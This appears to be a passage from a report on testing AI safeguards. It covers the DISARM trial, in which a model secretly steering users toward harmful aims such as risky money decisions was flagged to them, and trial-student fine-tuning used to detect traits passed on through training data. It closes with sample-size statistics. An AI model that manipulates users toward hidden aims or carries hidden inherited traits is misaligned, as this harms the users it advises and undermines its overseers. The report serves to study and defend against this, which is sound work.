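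Randomised trials can test safeguards too. In *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026) had 488 people ask for advice from a model that was secretly pursuing a harmful aim, such as steering someone who asked about money towards high-risk decisions. About half used an ordinary chat window. The others used DISARM, an interface that warned them after the model's third reply and then flagged each manipulative reply. They could click on a flagged reply to see the manipulative phrase, how it might affect them and what aim it might serve. Beliefs moved 15.3 points towards the model's aim in the ordinary chat and 3.3 points with DISARM, 78% less.

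This shows that accurate warnings can help, but DISARM did not have to detect the manipulation. The researchers made the model choose a tactic and an aim before writing each reply, and the flags came from that plan. When they tried to identify the tactics from the text alone, two human readers agreed only moderately with each other, and an AI classifier agreed with them barely more often than chance. A company could not yet expect the same result from adding this interface to a model whose plans it cannot see.

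The experiment doesn't show how much good advice people would reject because of false alarms, since every participant talked to a manipulative model. Both studies also measured what people believed or intended, and the petition experiments suggest that this is a poor guide to what people do.

### A trial student and a matched control

When the recipient is a training run, a developer can test the data on a trial student, a copy of the model that no user will talk to. The developer fine-tunes this copy on the data, and fine-tunes a second copy, the matched control, on the same amount of data from a teacher without the suspected trait. Both copies have the same starting weights and training settings. The developer then asks them the same questions and compares their answers.

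Without the control, the developer could mistake an ordinary preference for an inherited one. In the experiments by Cloud and colleagues, even the control student named the animal or tree in question 12% of the time.

For the control, a vendor that trains on saved conversations could use an earlier assistant version's replies to the same questions. But if both versions have the trait, both students may acquire it, and then the comparison will show little or no difference.

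Testing a small sample of the data can also give false reassurance. When Feng and colleagues used full fine-tuning, the preference for cats transferred strongly only with the larger set of number lists. A developer who tested 5% of that set would probably have approved all of it.

The developer should ask the trial student about related traits as well as the suspected one, using the system prompts that the finished product will use. Even then, the test can find only the traits that someone thinks to ask about.

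### How many trials a test needs

Suppose 20% of people sign a petition after a neutral chat and 25% sign after talking to the assistant. With 100 people in each group, a difference of five signatures could easily be chance. The usual formula for the number needed in each group is:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two rates. The 1.96 sets the standard significance threshold, at which chance alone would produce a "significant" difference 5% of the time. The 0.84 gives the test an 80% chance of detecting the rise if it is real (80% power). The calculation is 7.84 × (0.16 + 0.1875) / 0.0025, or about 1,100 people per group. Detecting a rise from 20% to 21% would take more than 25,000 per group, because the required number grows with the inverse square of the difference.

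Smith and colleagues calculated that they needed only about 130 people per group for DISARM, because they expected an effect of 0.35 standard deviations. The rise from 20% to 25% is an effect of about 0.12 standard deviations.

Ruling out rare failures takes many trials. Suppose a company runs 3,000 trials and nothing goes wrong. If the true failure rate were one in 1,000, the chance of seeing no failures would be 0.999³⁰⁰⁰, or about 5%. The company can therefore be 95% confident only that the rate is below about one in 1,000. With a million conversations a day, that could still mean almost 1,000 failures daily. To show with the same confidence that the rate is below one in a million, the company would need about three million trials without a failure.

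Sharma and colleagues found severe potential for distorting users' beliefs in about one in 1,300 conversations with Claude. A random sample of 3,000 conversations would have about a 10% chance of containing no such case.

These calculations also assume that the trials are independent and resemble real use. If none of the 3,000 conversations includes a supplier with a new bank account number, they provide no evidence about whether the note calling its invoices routine is dangerous.
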